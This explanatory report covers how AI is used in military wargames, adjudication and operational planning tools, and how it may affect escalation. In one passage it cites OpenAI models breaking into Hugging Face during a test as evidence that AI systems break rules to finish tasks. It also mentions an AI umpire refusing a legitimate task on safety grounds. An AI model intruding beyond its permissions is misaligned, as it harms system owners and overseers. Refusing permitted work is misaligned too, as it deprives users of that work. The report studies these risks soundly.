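# AI in wargames and immersive command centres, and the risk of military escalation

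## Wargames, command centres and escalation: the basic ideas

A wargame is a structured contest in which opposing players make decisions in a simulated conflict and deal with the results. Prussian officers developed the modern form in the 1820s, and armed forces in most countries have since used wargames to train commanders and test plans. They are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to wargames, to the software headquarters use to plan real operations, and to the command rooms where staff follow those operations on large displays or through headsets. Critics fear that these tools will leave commanders less time for judgement and make a crisis more likely to grow into a war. The tools might also give commanders better information and more options short of force.

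### How a wargame runs

Suppose a wargame's scenario involves two invented states, Blue and Red, which share a river border and both claim an island in the river. A Blue patrol boat has disappeared near the island, and two Red battalions are exercising thirty kilometres from the bank. Four people play Blue's leaders in one room, four play Red's in another, and a control team sits in a third. Each side gets a briefing that contains only what its intelligence services could plausibly know.

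The first move covers one day, and the players have an hour to discuss it. Blue's team sends surveillance drones along the river and moves an air-defence battery up to the bank to protect them. Red's team, unaware of this, tells its battalions to practise laying a pontoon bridge. Both teams give written orders to the control team, which decides the results of their moves. This is called adjudication. The control team puts the chance that Red notices the battery at two in three, rolls a die, and tells Red's players that their radar has found a launcher of unknown type near the river.

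Red's players now argue. One points out that some launchers of that size could hit aircraft over Red's nearest airfield, and the team decides to shoot down a drone as a warning. Blue's players, who thought they had taken a purely defensive step, must respond to what looks to them like an unprovoked attack. The game continues in this way for perhaps five or six moves. Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, describes this cycle as the essential tempo of a wargame: the player studies a situation, picks a future state to aim for and chooses a way to get there, and adjudication then tests that choice against the opponent's.

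Afterwards, both teams meet for a debrief, where Blue's team first learns how Red's team interpreted the battery. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) treats the debrief as essential to the analysis because it brings out why players made their moves, which a log of those moves doesn't show.

Control teams can adjudicate in several ways. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) distinguishes free adjudication, where umpires rely on their professional judgement, from rigid adjudication, where fixed rules and data settle everything. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire may overrule what the rules produce, and in some games the players and umpires agree on the outcome. An umpire who thinks Red would never dare to fire on a drone can steer the game away from that outcome without anyone noticing. The Ministry advises umpires to use as light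 a touch as possible so that they don't become the dominant player. It also warns against nudging results towards the average, because this can hide how badly a plan would fare with a little bad luck.

A simulation, in the sense that matters for AI, is a computer model that calculates what happens in a conflict from given forces, orders and rules, with or without players. People often confuse it with a wargame. In the river crisis, a simulation could replace the die. The control team would enter the positions of the battery and of Red's radar, and the program would return a probability of detection. The UK Ministry of Defence likens a simulation to an engine, which may determine the outcomes of a wargame but is not itself the wargame. The program could also run ten thousand times overnight with simple rules in place of both governments, and then nobody would be making decisions. NATO Allied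 Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* requires a wargame to have human players and classes automated decisions as computer-assisted analysis, though specialists dispute whether a contest between AI players can count as a wargame.

### Teaching, exploratory and analytic games

A teaching game gives its players practice. A staff college could run the river crisis every term to teach officers to write clear orders with half the facts missing, and nobody would need to study the outcomes closely.

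An exploratory game is a search for things that planners have missed. During the Second World War the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit used such games to work out how German submarines were attacking convoys at night. Its staff played out how a submarine might best approach, and correctly theorised that the submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships instead of firing from outside the convoy.

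Analytic games are designed to answer a question set in advance. Panda and Reddie also count exploratory games as analytic, but they distinguish a growing group of games that researchers design for repeated play, to draw inferences from the pattern of results. For example, sixty teams might face the same river crisis, thirty with an AI adviser and thirty without, while the researchers count how many teams in each group fire first.

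A single game can show that something is possible but not how likely it is. In 1902–03 two captains at the naval academy in St Petersburg played out a future war with Japan, with Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky as umpire. Their report argued that the best way to defeat Russia's squadrons in the Far East would be a surprise attack without a declaration of war, and in February 1904 Japan opened its war that way at Port Arthur. The UK Ministry of Defence uses the case to show that a game can identify a danger as plausible and worth attention, but does not claim that the game predicted the attack. No two runs are alike, because players make different choices and chance adds to the variation. Repeated play partly solves this problem, but a game that sixty teams can finish in an afternoon has to be far simpler than a real crisis.

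### What a headquarters does in a crisis

Suppose now that the river crisis is real. Blue's military headquarters first works out what is happening. Patrol reports, drone video, radar tracks and intercepted radio traffic arrive at different times and often contradict one another. Staff officers work out which reports concern the same object and enter the result on the common operating picture. This is the shared display of forces, sensor tracks and events that the headquarters works from. An immersive command centre is a physical or virtual command room that puts this picture around its users on large displays, in three dimensions or through headsets.

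Planners then prepare several courses of action, which are candidate plans for the commander to compare. Here one plan might leave the battery where it is, another might pull it back and send a protest through the embassy, and a third might add a second battery and jam Red's radar. Officers compare the plans by playing each one through against colleagues who act as Red. The UK Ministry of Defence thinks these course-of-action wargames are probably the most common kind in defence. The commander picks a plan, often with changes, and the staff turn it into orders for each unit, with deadlines. The picture changes as the units report back, and the staff repeat the process.

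Software can assist with any of this. A decision support system assesses a situation or proposes options, while a person formally makes the decision. If the software scores the three plans only on speed and expected losses, its comparison won't show the commander how Red is likely to interpret each one. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, argues that air planners should advise their commanders on the escalation risks of every prospective course of action and avoid plans that risk great strategic harm for a tactical advantage.

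### Three kinds of escalation

The same study defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. More violence is therefore not always escalation, and an act that one side considers routine can still be escalation if the other side sees it as significant. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against Bosnian Serb forces, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defence target for purely practical reasons. Serb leaders had not seen cruise missiles in that conflict before and saw their use as a major escalation.

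Escalation is deliberate when leaders know, at least roughly, that an act will cross such a threshold and go ahead anyway. Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War is a standard example. German leaders hoped to cripple the British war economy, but the campaign brought the United States into the war much sooner than they had expected. Leaders also escalate deliberately to send a message, as Red's players did when they shot down the drone.

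Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory. As United Nations forces advanced into North Korea in late 1950, American leaders considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China's leaders had tried to signal that they would fight, but they did so too subtly and did not realise that Washington had missed the message. Chinese troops entered the war, which continued for more than two years. Blue's air-defence battery is a smaller example of inadvertent escalation.

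Accidental escalation starts with an event that no leader intended, such as a navigation error, a mechanical fault, or a unit that misunderstands or ignores its orders. For example, on 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz, the bombing campaign against British cities.

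The remedies differ and can interfere with each other. Threats may deter a government from escalating on purpose, but they don't stop it from crossing a threshold it cannot see. To avoid that, each side needs to know what the other would regard as going too far. Preventing accidents requires training, reliable equipment and clear rules on when to fire. *Dangerous Thresholds* notes that measures to deter deliberate escalation may make accidents more likely, and that gestures meant to prevent a misunderstanding may look like reluctance to fight and invite a deliberate attack. An AI tool could likewise reduce one of these dangers while increasing another.

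### Kahn's ladder

In *On Escalation* (1965), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn arranged the possible steps of a conflict as a ladder of 44 rungs. According to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965), the lowest rung is an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously. The ladder then crosses six thresholds to reach "spasm war", in which a nation fires its whole arsenal to cause as much destruction as it can. Prospect magazine lists "Confrontation of Wills" as the fourth rung, "Large Conventional War" as the twelfth, and "Barely Nuclear War", the first use of nuclear weapons, as the fifteenth. Nearly thirty further ways of using nuclear weapons follow.

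James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies who wrote on AI and escalation for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that states in a crisis can skip rungs of the escalation ladder and can climb down as well as up. Two adversaries can also be on different rungs at the same time. For example, Blue's players may think they are still making gestures while Red's think they are watching preparations for a battle. An umpire could not describe that situation accurately with a single number.

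Kahn knew most of this and gave a chapter to the defects of the ladder metaphor. He also drew a separate, hypothetical ladder for the Soviet Union and offered another image, a department-store lift with seven floors, each with options of varying intensity. The lift separates doing more of the same from moving to a new level of conflict, a difference that is easy to lose among 44 rungs. The historian Lawrence Freedman told Prospect that he still finds the ladder "too neat". *Dangerous Thresholds* adds that nobody can fall up a ladder, whereas states do escalate without meaning to. It instead compares escalation to a climber crossing a treacherous slope with all-out war at the bottom. Still, a researcher who wants to show that one game ended worse than another needs some ranking of acts, and the choice of ranking will affect the answer.

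### How an AI program comes to choose a move

Military games and planning tools often use two kinds of AI program. One kind is trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in a simulation. The program, usually called an agent, starts with more or less random moves. After each move, the simulation returns a new situation and a number, the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to make moves that led to high rewards more likely. Over a very large number of games, this raises the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward after the first move, r₂ is the reward after the second, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

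The designer's choice of reward can determine whether an agent learns to fire first. Suppose Blue gains 10 points for holding the island and loses 1 for each vehicle destroyed. If firing first wins the island in 80 per cent of simulated games and loses four vehicles on average, it is worth 8 − 4 = 4 points. If waiting wins it in half of the games and loses two vehicles, it is worth 5 − 2 = 3, so training will favour firing first. With a 5-point penalty for opening fire, firing first is worth −1 and training will favour waiting. The agent will learn to avoid war only if the designer penalises it and the simulated Red hits back about as hard as the real one would.

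A large language model (LLM) chooses its moves differently. Its developers train it on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and then train it further on examples and on human ratings of its answers. This second stage often uses reinforcement learning too, with the ratings as a source of reward. To make an LLM play Blue, a researcher writes a prompt that sets out the role, the situation and usually a list of permitted actions. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. This process repeats until the text contains a decision. Because the pick is usually partly random, the same prompt can produce a diplomatic protest on one run and an air strike on the next. The model can also write out reasons for its move, which makes it look like a human player at a debrief, but it produces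 those reasons by the same token-by-token process, and they may not describe what led to the move.

Either program could affect the river crisis in several ways. Playing Red in a wargame, it could train Blue's officers to expect an enemy who always shoots. In the headquarters, it could rank the plan with the second battery highest because that plan loses the fewest vehicles, or mark an ambiguous radar track as hostile on the command centre's wall display when the commander has only minutes to act. It could also warn the staff that Red may see the battery as an offensive weapon, or finish routine work fast enough to leave another hour for debate. How could AI in these tools make escalation more or less likely, and how good is the evidence for each route?

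## How AI is used inside a wargame

The control team for the river crisis could use AI for almost any of its work, from the first draft of the scenario to the final report. A wargaming practitioner writes in Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026) that most of these uses were only demonstrations a year or so ago and are now fairly normal for teams that have put in the time. Evaluation lags behind use. The U.S. Naval War College (2026) held what it calls the first conference on AI in analytical wargaming only in September 2026, and much of the public evidence comes from single trials reported by their own organisers.

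### Writing the scenario

A designer gives an LLM the question the game should answer, the forces on each side and any facts that must stay fixed. The LLM returns a history of the dispute, a briefing for each team and a set of injects, which are new events the control team introduces during play. In the river crisis, one inject might be a leaked video that seems to show the missing patrol boat on fire.

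An LLM can write injects, the new events introduced during a wargame, in response to what the players have just done. Injects that a designer wrote weeks earlier may no longer fit by the fourth move. Snow Globe, an experimental platform that runs open-ended wargames on LLMs, can generate injects during play. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, built the platform and has tested it with the CIA. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports that In-Q-Tel also connected it to a dataset of 496 historical crises, which supplies a library of ready-made games.

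LLMs sometimes invent facts, which is usually called hallucination. Brennan and colleagues consider this a benefit in a wargame, because the AI has to blend real facts with a fictional world. Given very little background on the invented countries in one scenario, Snow Globe still produced plausible accounts of how they would behave. Invention is acceptable for the politics of Blue and Red, which exist only in the game, but less so for technical details such as a launcher's range. If the LLM gives that range as sixty kilometres in Red's briefing and forty in Blue's, the game will produce a misunderstanding that has nothing to do with how governments think, so someone still has to check every number against a fixed list.

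### Playing a side

A reinforcement-learning agent needs a simulator to practise in, a list of permitted actions and a reward. Chance, Pender and colleagues, in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, trained such agents to play Red for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. In one scenario, Blue's tanks and frigate advance on a stretch of coast along fixed routes, and Red must hold it with forces that include a frigate and six fighter aircraft. At each step, a Red unit can attack or move two kilometres in one of four directions. The agent earns 0.5 points for a move, 5 for an attack and 100 for winning, plus one point for each of the game's 10,800 steps left when it wins. A win after 3,000 steps is therefore worth 7,900 points, of which 7,800 are for speed.

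The team also tried a reward for curiosity. A second neural network predicts the next moment of the game, and the agent gets a larger bonus the more the prediction differs from what happens. Early in training the predictions are poor almost everywhere, so the agent tries many different manoeuvres. The bonus shrinks as the network improves.

In another scenario, Red's air force had to stop Blue's armour before it captured two bridges. Red's chance of winning reached 91 per cent after 17,587 practice games against a stronger Blue, and training and testing took about 16 hours in total on a cloud machine. This is a strong result inside the simulation, but the simulation left out morale, fatigue and fuel, so Red isn't penalised for a plan that exhausts every crew. Neither scenario's permitted actions include a warning, a ceasefire or a phone call, so an agent like this can't show Blue's officers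 a negotiated way out of the crisis, though it might show them an attack they hadn't thought of.

An LLM player needs a prompt and a memory of earlier moves, but no simulator or training for the particular game. The model normally retains nothing from one request to the next, so the software adds a record of play to each new prompt. If that record grows too long, the software has to cut or summarise it, and an assurance that Red gave on the first move may be lost by the fifth. However, the LLM can respond to an order that nobody foresaw, such as Blue's offer to search for the patrol boat jointly.

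In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a wargame in which ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the set-up in unusual detail. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort has anchored near Svalbard, in waters where Norway controls the seabed's resources. The game ran for five turns. In each round of discussion, the NATO players had thirty minutes to agree on a response by majority, and if they failed, the alliance took no action. Each turn, ChatGPT made one decision for Russia, usually a package of several measures, and a gamemaster checked it only for obvious errors.

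The prompt described Russia's priorities and assigned weights to its institutions, with the greatest weight for Putin's regime. It also set an escalation penalty equal to the average of three risks: NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. Averaging can hide a danger, because a move with a 0.9 risk of retaliation on a scale from 0 to 1, and no other risk, gets a penalty of just 0.3. Unlike an agent's reward, such weights are only text in the prompt, and nothing guarantees that the LLM's answer follows from them. Under the rules, NATO's use of force would add 0.1 to the weight of Russia's defence ministry, but Wolfe found that adjustments of this size made no meaningful difference to Russia's behaviour.

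ChatGPT was a capable opponent. When Norway tried to board the platform, Russia blocked the approach with armed coastguard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged film of the boarding and began deniable underwater operations. The NATO players split between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument.

The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia nevertheless found this Russia too reasonable. It never made a nuclear threat, approached another leader privately or acted disproportionately. It also tended to increase the pressure in steady steps, sometimes apparently regardless of what NATO did. Wolfe suggests that the penalty encouraged caution and that LLMs, trained on a broad mass of text, default to measured, consensus-style answers. A second game without the penalty could have helped to separate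 these explanations.

ChatGPT also made plain mistakes. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, although Russia exports none to Poland. It cited a 1974 maritime convention to justify a "Scientific Safety Zone", but Latvia's attaché pointed out during play that the convention provides for no such zone. Its orders also met none of the breakdowns, corruption or false reports that slow the real Russian state. Wolfe recommends that future prompts set a strategic objective at the start, describe the leader's temperament and tell the AI to list the alternatives it rejected. That list would give reviewers more to question, although an LLM's stated reasons may not match what produced its move. The institute did not run the same game with a human Red team, so it is unknown whether people would have seemed more convincing.

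Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that LLMs will ever match people in a matrix game, an open-ended format in which players propose actions and argue for why they would succeed. People have grudges and favourites, forget things in patterns that are hard to model, and ultimately play for survival. Cohen thinks an LLM is a worse stand-in for a human player because it draws on more information than the best-read policy expert. She also doubts that an LLM would keep a secret, citing the OpenAI models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. She takes this to show that such systems will break rules to finish a task.

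The control team can partly solve the secrecy problem by running a separate copy of the model for each side and giving each copy only its own side's briefing, though this won't stop Red's copy from revealing Red's plans in a negotiation. The objection about temperament is harder to answer, and the George Mason reviewers noticed the same gap in an actual game. Cohen makes an exception for decisions that a state actually intends to leave to LLMs. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) argues more broadly that if AI systems will inform national security decisions, wargames need to include them wherever they would appear in the real process.

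AI in a wargame often advises a human player. In April 2025, six people played a Snow Globe game about a geopolitical crisis with AI assistants running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They chose from personas such as Pacifist, which prefers the least aggressive option, and Aggressor, which prefers the most aggressive one. Aggressor supplied a detailed list of military strategies on request. In a survey afterwards, three-quarters of respondents said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Probably only four people answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. All the respondents said the assistant seemed accurate, but only one of the six players had asked an assistant for its sources.

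The choice of model can also override the persona. In testing, the small Mistral 7B model often leaned towards diplomatic negotiation even in roles that called for something else, and the larger GPT-3.5 did so less. A control team that changes models between games may change how Red behaves even if Red's briefing stays the same.

### Adjudicating the moves

A control team can get a ruling from a simulation or from an LLM. The US Air Force used simulation in GE 26, a two-week game that ended on 27 March 2026 in Alexandria, Virginia. More than 150 participants played six moves, each covering 24 hours of a future conflict, and physics-based models informed the rulings. Jamison (2026) reports in *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform* that this was the first operational use of WarMatrix, the Air Force's new wargaming platform. WarMatrix combines a game's data, models and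 workflows in one system, uses AI to speed up analysis, and records decisions and the evidence for them so that people can trace an outcome later. Its designers intend humans to keep oversight. Jamison, whose account is based on an Air Force statement, gives no measure of whether the rulings were quicker or better than those of an ordinary control team.

The Naval War College has been more open about the drawbacks. Global 21, the largest game in its history, brought over 700 participants to Newport, Rhode Island, for nine 20-hour days. The college used Virtual Wizard, a set of detailed simulation tools, to help decide whether forces had found, located and tracked certain ships. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk (November 2026), describes how using these tools affected the game.

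Traditionally, the control team settles results in a pause between moves, usually overnight. A detailed simulation takes a long time to run and may stop for human decisions, so adjudication spreads into the players' day. The simulation also needs details that senior commanders don't normally specify, such as a ship's exact course or the number of missiles in a salvo. The college therefore appointed a few players to a Battle Watch, where they acted as subordinate commanders and made these tactical decisions minute by minute, within the orders their teams had submitted. Analysts then had to work out which decisions came from the commanders and which from the Watch. This distinction is important for research on escalation. If a Red ship opens fire, Red's leaders may have ordered it, or an officer on the Watch may have made a tactical choice that the leaders would have forbidden.

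Compton and colleagues also warn that a model's technical requirements can start to determine how the game is run. If the model needs an hour to run, designers may build the turns around that hour, and if it accepts only certain kinds of data, players have to give orders that fit.

An LLM needs much less detail, which is part of its appeal to teachers. The US Army War College tried LLMs in Pacific Strategy, a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Its online journal, War Room, described the game in September 2025. Student teams submit a map and a written plan, usually five to ten pages. The instructors upload the plans to an LLM that already has the scenario book and each team's private instructions. They prompt it to find where the plans conflict and recommend an outcome. In the first trial, they gave it no criteria, and it produced three of its own, including the balance between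 risk and decisiveness.

When the plans led to large-scale combat, the instructors decided the outcome and the LLM filled in the losses. In one report, a landing force in southern Taiwan lost about 70 per cent of two amphibious brigades. The LLM consulted the list of forces in the scenario book to produce such figures, and War Room mentions no combat model. Instructors also had to correct details the LLM had invented. The government-provided AI service kept freezing and losing information, so the teams switched to commercial chatbots, often using instructors' private subscriptions. That worried the college, because even an unclassified game can reveal how American officers think.

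NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway ran a more systematic comparison, Frontlines of Rasputitsa, in November 2025. AI first played through a complete wargame alone. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that the story held together well but that the AI made critical procedural errors. When people joined in, the AI was good at teaching the rules but less good at carrying them out. For a final test, the organisers gave it the rules in structured formats, which could mean separate fields for the type of unit, its range and the result of an attack instead of a paragraph in a rulebook. The AI then followed the rules significantly better, though the centre gives no error counts.

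In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how often an AI umpire contradicts itself. The test used 378 actions from nine games of a scripted exercise. Each player stated an action's chance of success, the umpire turned this into a target number, and a twenty-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and changed only the umpire, so any change in the outcome had to come from the ruling.

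In the river crisis, suppose an umpire puts the chance that Red notices the battery at 65 per cent. Red then needs to roll an 8 or higher. If the same umpire settles on 50 per cent in a second run, Red needs an 11 or higher, so it now misses the battery on a roll of 8, 9 or 10. Red then has no reason to fire on the drone, and a game that was heading for war stays peaceful.

When an LLM could set the target freely, running it again changed 14 to 16 per cent of outcomes, compared with 3 to 6 per cent when it could only adjust a number from the rulebook. The games averaged 42 actions each, so rerunning an LLM umpire that sets targets freely would change about six outcomes per game. The choice of LLM seemed to matter less. Switching between Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only about 3 percentage points more outcomes than running the same model again, and nine games are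 too few to confirm that difference.

Epstein also tried a panel of four AI judges. The panel changed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the rulebook alone had produced. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the total number of successes differed by only 8, and the overall success rate hides most of the changes.

The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its scripted players could not react to rulings. In a live game, one changed result leads to different moves and then to different rulings, so real games may be less stable than those in the study. A stable umpire can also be wrong, since a rulebook can give the same wrong answer every time.

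Other faults are specific to LLMs. Epstein reviews earlier studies which found that LLM judges favour longer answers and text from their own model. An AI umpire might therefore favour the team that writes the longest orders, or a Red player that runs on the same model. In Epstein's pilot, one judge failed because it refused on safety grounds, which would be a problem for an umpire in a wargame.

Many of the proposed remedies are borrowed from how organisers handle human umpires. The control team can log the reason for each ruling, rotate umpires, take the median of several estimates and show players the record at the debrief. Epstein also wants organisers to report how often an umpire gives different rulings on the same question and how many rulings each conclusion depends on. One published finding from the exercise depended on 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed with every re-run.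 One remedy, using the spread of the panel's estimates to identify fragile rulings, did not work.

Tying the LLM to a rulebook has the best support so far, from both the NATO trial and Epstein's figures. But it brings back an old problem, because rules don't cover moves that nobody expected, and handling such moves was a large part of the reason to use an LLM.

### Recording and analysing

By the end of a game, the control team has orders, maps, survey forms and perhaps forty hours of recorded talk. An analyst can give all this to an LLM along with the research questions and get a summary, a list of key decisions and a first draft of the report. ITEC's *Applying artificial intelligence techniques to improve wargaming design and delivery* (2025) also proposes summaries during play and an archive of past games that AI tools could search for relevant lessons. Before the game, LLMs could also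 turn its objectives into a data collection plan.

In Global 21, analysts loaded several streams of data into MAGE, an AI system from the Air Force Wargaming Institute. They kept its findings separate from their own, then compared the two. Compton and colleagues concluded that AI tools are improving but cannot yet handle the complexity of wargame data. The tools can struggle to recognise which player decisions mattered, combine different kinds of sources, and pick out important events from the background noise of combat. This conclusion applies to the tools on the college's secure network, which may be weaker than the best commercial ones.

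This could happen in the river crisis, where the turning point is one Red player's remark about the launcher's possible range. The summary "Red discussed the battery and then fired on a drone" would be accurate but would omit why the shooting started.

### False precision and repeated games

Two of the three officials who wrote about Global 21 had already warned against too much technology. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) argue that wargames exist to explore how people decide under stress and with incomplete information, and that more precise combat results seldom help with this. Players can ask a human umpire why an aircraft carrier survived a missile salvo and dispute the answer, but people often accept the same ruling without question when a model produces it with a detailed chart. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar call this automation bias, the tendency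 to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt.

The chart depends on assumptions about untested weapons and an enemy's behaviour, many of which are hidden in code. If a result depends on ten independent assumptions, each 90 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Players may also stop thinking about the enemy and look for ways to beat the machine. A commander could then change a real war plan to defeat a simulated opponent.

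Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar offer no experiment in which players deferred more to a model than to an umpire. Human umpires also have hidden assumptions. An umpire who thinks Red would never fire on a drone may not have written that down, whereas an analyst with access to a simulation's code can check it for such assumptions. The three do not reject models altogether. They would run common engagements in advance to give umpires tables of likely results, and use simulations to work out which sensors can detect which forces, since that is mostly physics. Virtual Wizard did this kind of work in Global 21, but even in that role the simulation strained the game's schedule.

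Supporters of AI can argue that its main advantage is repetition. Human games are expensive, so a team usually gets one or two runs with a single group of players. Turn Zero describes a practitioner who can now run a scenario thousands of times before the players sit down, varying the starting conditions, enemy choices and dice rolls. War on the Rocks reports that most of the "analytic" games its contributors reviewed had too few control runs and did not properly test whether their results could be due to chance.

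If Red fires first in 30 per cent of games, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way with sixty games and about 1 point with six thousand. The larger margin could easily hide the effect of an AI adviser.

That margin accounts only for chance, though. If the LLM playing Red is twice as likely to fire as Red's real leaders, six thousand games will give a precise estimate of the wrong rate. The runs also all come from one model, so they don't represent six thousand different cabinets. This is why Panda and Reddie insist that games between LLMs provide data on LLMs, not on the human behaviour behind conflict.

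Repeated runs are more useful for comparing versions of a game. A team could keep the model and prompt constant, move Blue's battery ten kilometres back from the river, and check whether Red fires less often. In the War on the Rocks trials, AI players behaved very differently once Red had an explicit goal, but each version was run only a few times, which was not enough to establish why. Thousands of runs could test such a difference for a small fraction of the cost of a human game. The team could then invite people to play the two versions that differed most and see whether they react to the change as the LLM did.

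## How simulation becomes a planning tool for real operations

A simulation that settles results in a wargame can also compare plans for a real operation. WarMatrix, the US Air Force's wargaming platform, already combines data and combat models much as a planning tool would. In a real headquarters, however, an error that would have taught wargame players a false lesson could lead a commander to order the wrong plan.

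### From draft plan to ranked list

A planner gives the software the mission, a map, the position of every known unit and a list of orders that friendly units can carry out. An LLM or a search program then drafts several courses of action, each with an order for every unit. The software simulates each plan against a model of the enemy, usually many times, then averages the results, converts them into a score and ranks the plans. The commander picks one or asks for changes, which restart the process. Engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory have been connecting LLMs to AFSIM, a combat simulator that the US military commonly uses, according to CSIAC's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis*.

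Suppose Blue wants to search the river for its missing patrol boat and uses software to compare the three plans from the river crisis. The software scores each plan as the percentage of the disputed stretch that Blue's drones search, minus 5 points for each drone or vehicle lost and 2 points for each day the search takes.

| Plan | River searched | Expected losses | Days | Score | Chance that Red attacks | Score with escalation |
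|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second battery and jam Red's radar | 90% | 4 | 3 | 64 | 50% | −36 |
| Leave the battery in place | 60% | 3 | 6 | 33 | 20% | −7 |
| Pull the battery back and protest | 40% | 1 | 10 | 15 | 5% | 5 |

By the first score, the second battery is easily the best plan. The last column reverses the ranking by subtracting 200 points multiplied by the chance that Red attacks across the river, which treats an attack as equivalent to losing forty vehicles. A designer who leaves escalation out in effect gives it a weight of zero, and a commander who sees only the first score can't tell that the top plan carries an even chance of war. The loss figures are also misleading because the simulation counted losses only during a three-day search, so they would omit any deaths from a Red attack on the fifth day.

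The ranking now depends on the weight, which someone has to choose. Below about 103 points, adding a second battery still comes first. Between 103 and 120 the best plan is to leave the existing battery in place, and above 120 it is to pull it back. The ranking depends just as much on the estimate of Red's reaction. If the staff put the chance of an attack after a second battery at 25 per cent instead of 50, that plan scores 14 even with the 200-point weight and returns to the top. The staff can use physics to calculate how far Red's radar reaches, but not what Red's leaders will think a second battery is for.

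### COA-GPT

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early version of this loop, built at the US Army's research laboratory. It used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, an LLM now several generations old. The prompt contained short excerpts from military doctrine, a description of the terrain and a list of all friendly and enemy units with their coordinates. The mission was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy all enemy forces and seize an objective on the far side. The LLM had to order each friendly unit either to move to a point and fight anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit.

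A person commented on the draft, and the LLM revised it. Goecks and Waytowich used the same two comments throughout to keep the comparison fair. The first was to have both aviation units attack the enemy's aircraft. After the person approved the plan, the program ran it in a modified version of the game StarCraft II. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat over a bridge.

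The researchers generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. Without human comments, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier reinforcement-learning agents, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The LLM produced its plans in seconds. With human comments, the scores rose and varied less, but the best version averaged 3.4 per cent below a human expert who played the scenario 15 times.

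COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because each unit kept its first order until the battle ended, whereas the expert and the trained agents could adjust throughout. That difference makes it hard to judge the quality of the plans from the score. The human expert was also playing a game with a mouse and keyboard, so the study didn't compare the LLM's speed or quality with that of a staff writing a plan.

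The simulated enemy was weak. Its ground forces moved to fixed positions at the crossings and fired when Blue's units came within range, and its aircraft flew a set patrol. It could not counterattack elsewhere, call for reinforcements or offer to talk. Blue's units had no order to wait or to warn, and they lost points for withdrawing. A plan that stopped at the river would have scored close to zero. This design is fine for testing whether an LLM can write workable orders for a battle that has already begun, but the same scoring would be dangerous in a headquarters still deciding whether to fight.

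COA-GPT is still experimental. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes its use in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, California, during the Army's largest experimental exercise. Soldiers can now direct the software by drawing on a shared map. The Army says the tool could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but its article was published during the exercise and gives no measurements.

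An LLM planner, like an LLM umpire, can give a different answer on a second run. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft's Copilot which military documents it could usefully summarise. When they repeated the conversation on another day, the list had changed for no apparent reason. In a headquarters, a second run might omit the plan that the first run ranked highest. Johansson and Riihonen favour using such models as aids that people oversee.

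### Thunderforge

Thunderforge is an attempt to bring AI planning and wargaming into the headquarters that would run a major war. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, gave the company Scale AI a prototype contract for it in March 2025. Microsoft and Anduril, a weapons and software company, are partners. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) reports that the military wanted software to summarise planning information, draft operations plans and orders, wargame courses of action automatically, and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks. The first users are the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

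The Defense Innovation Unit expects early versions to support campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment, which are much broader tasks than choosing which aircraft should hit which target. In these broader tasks, a plan's effect on the other side's leaders can matter more than the losses in any one battle.

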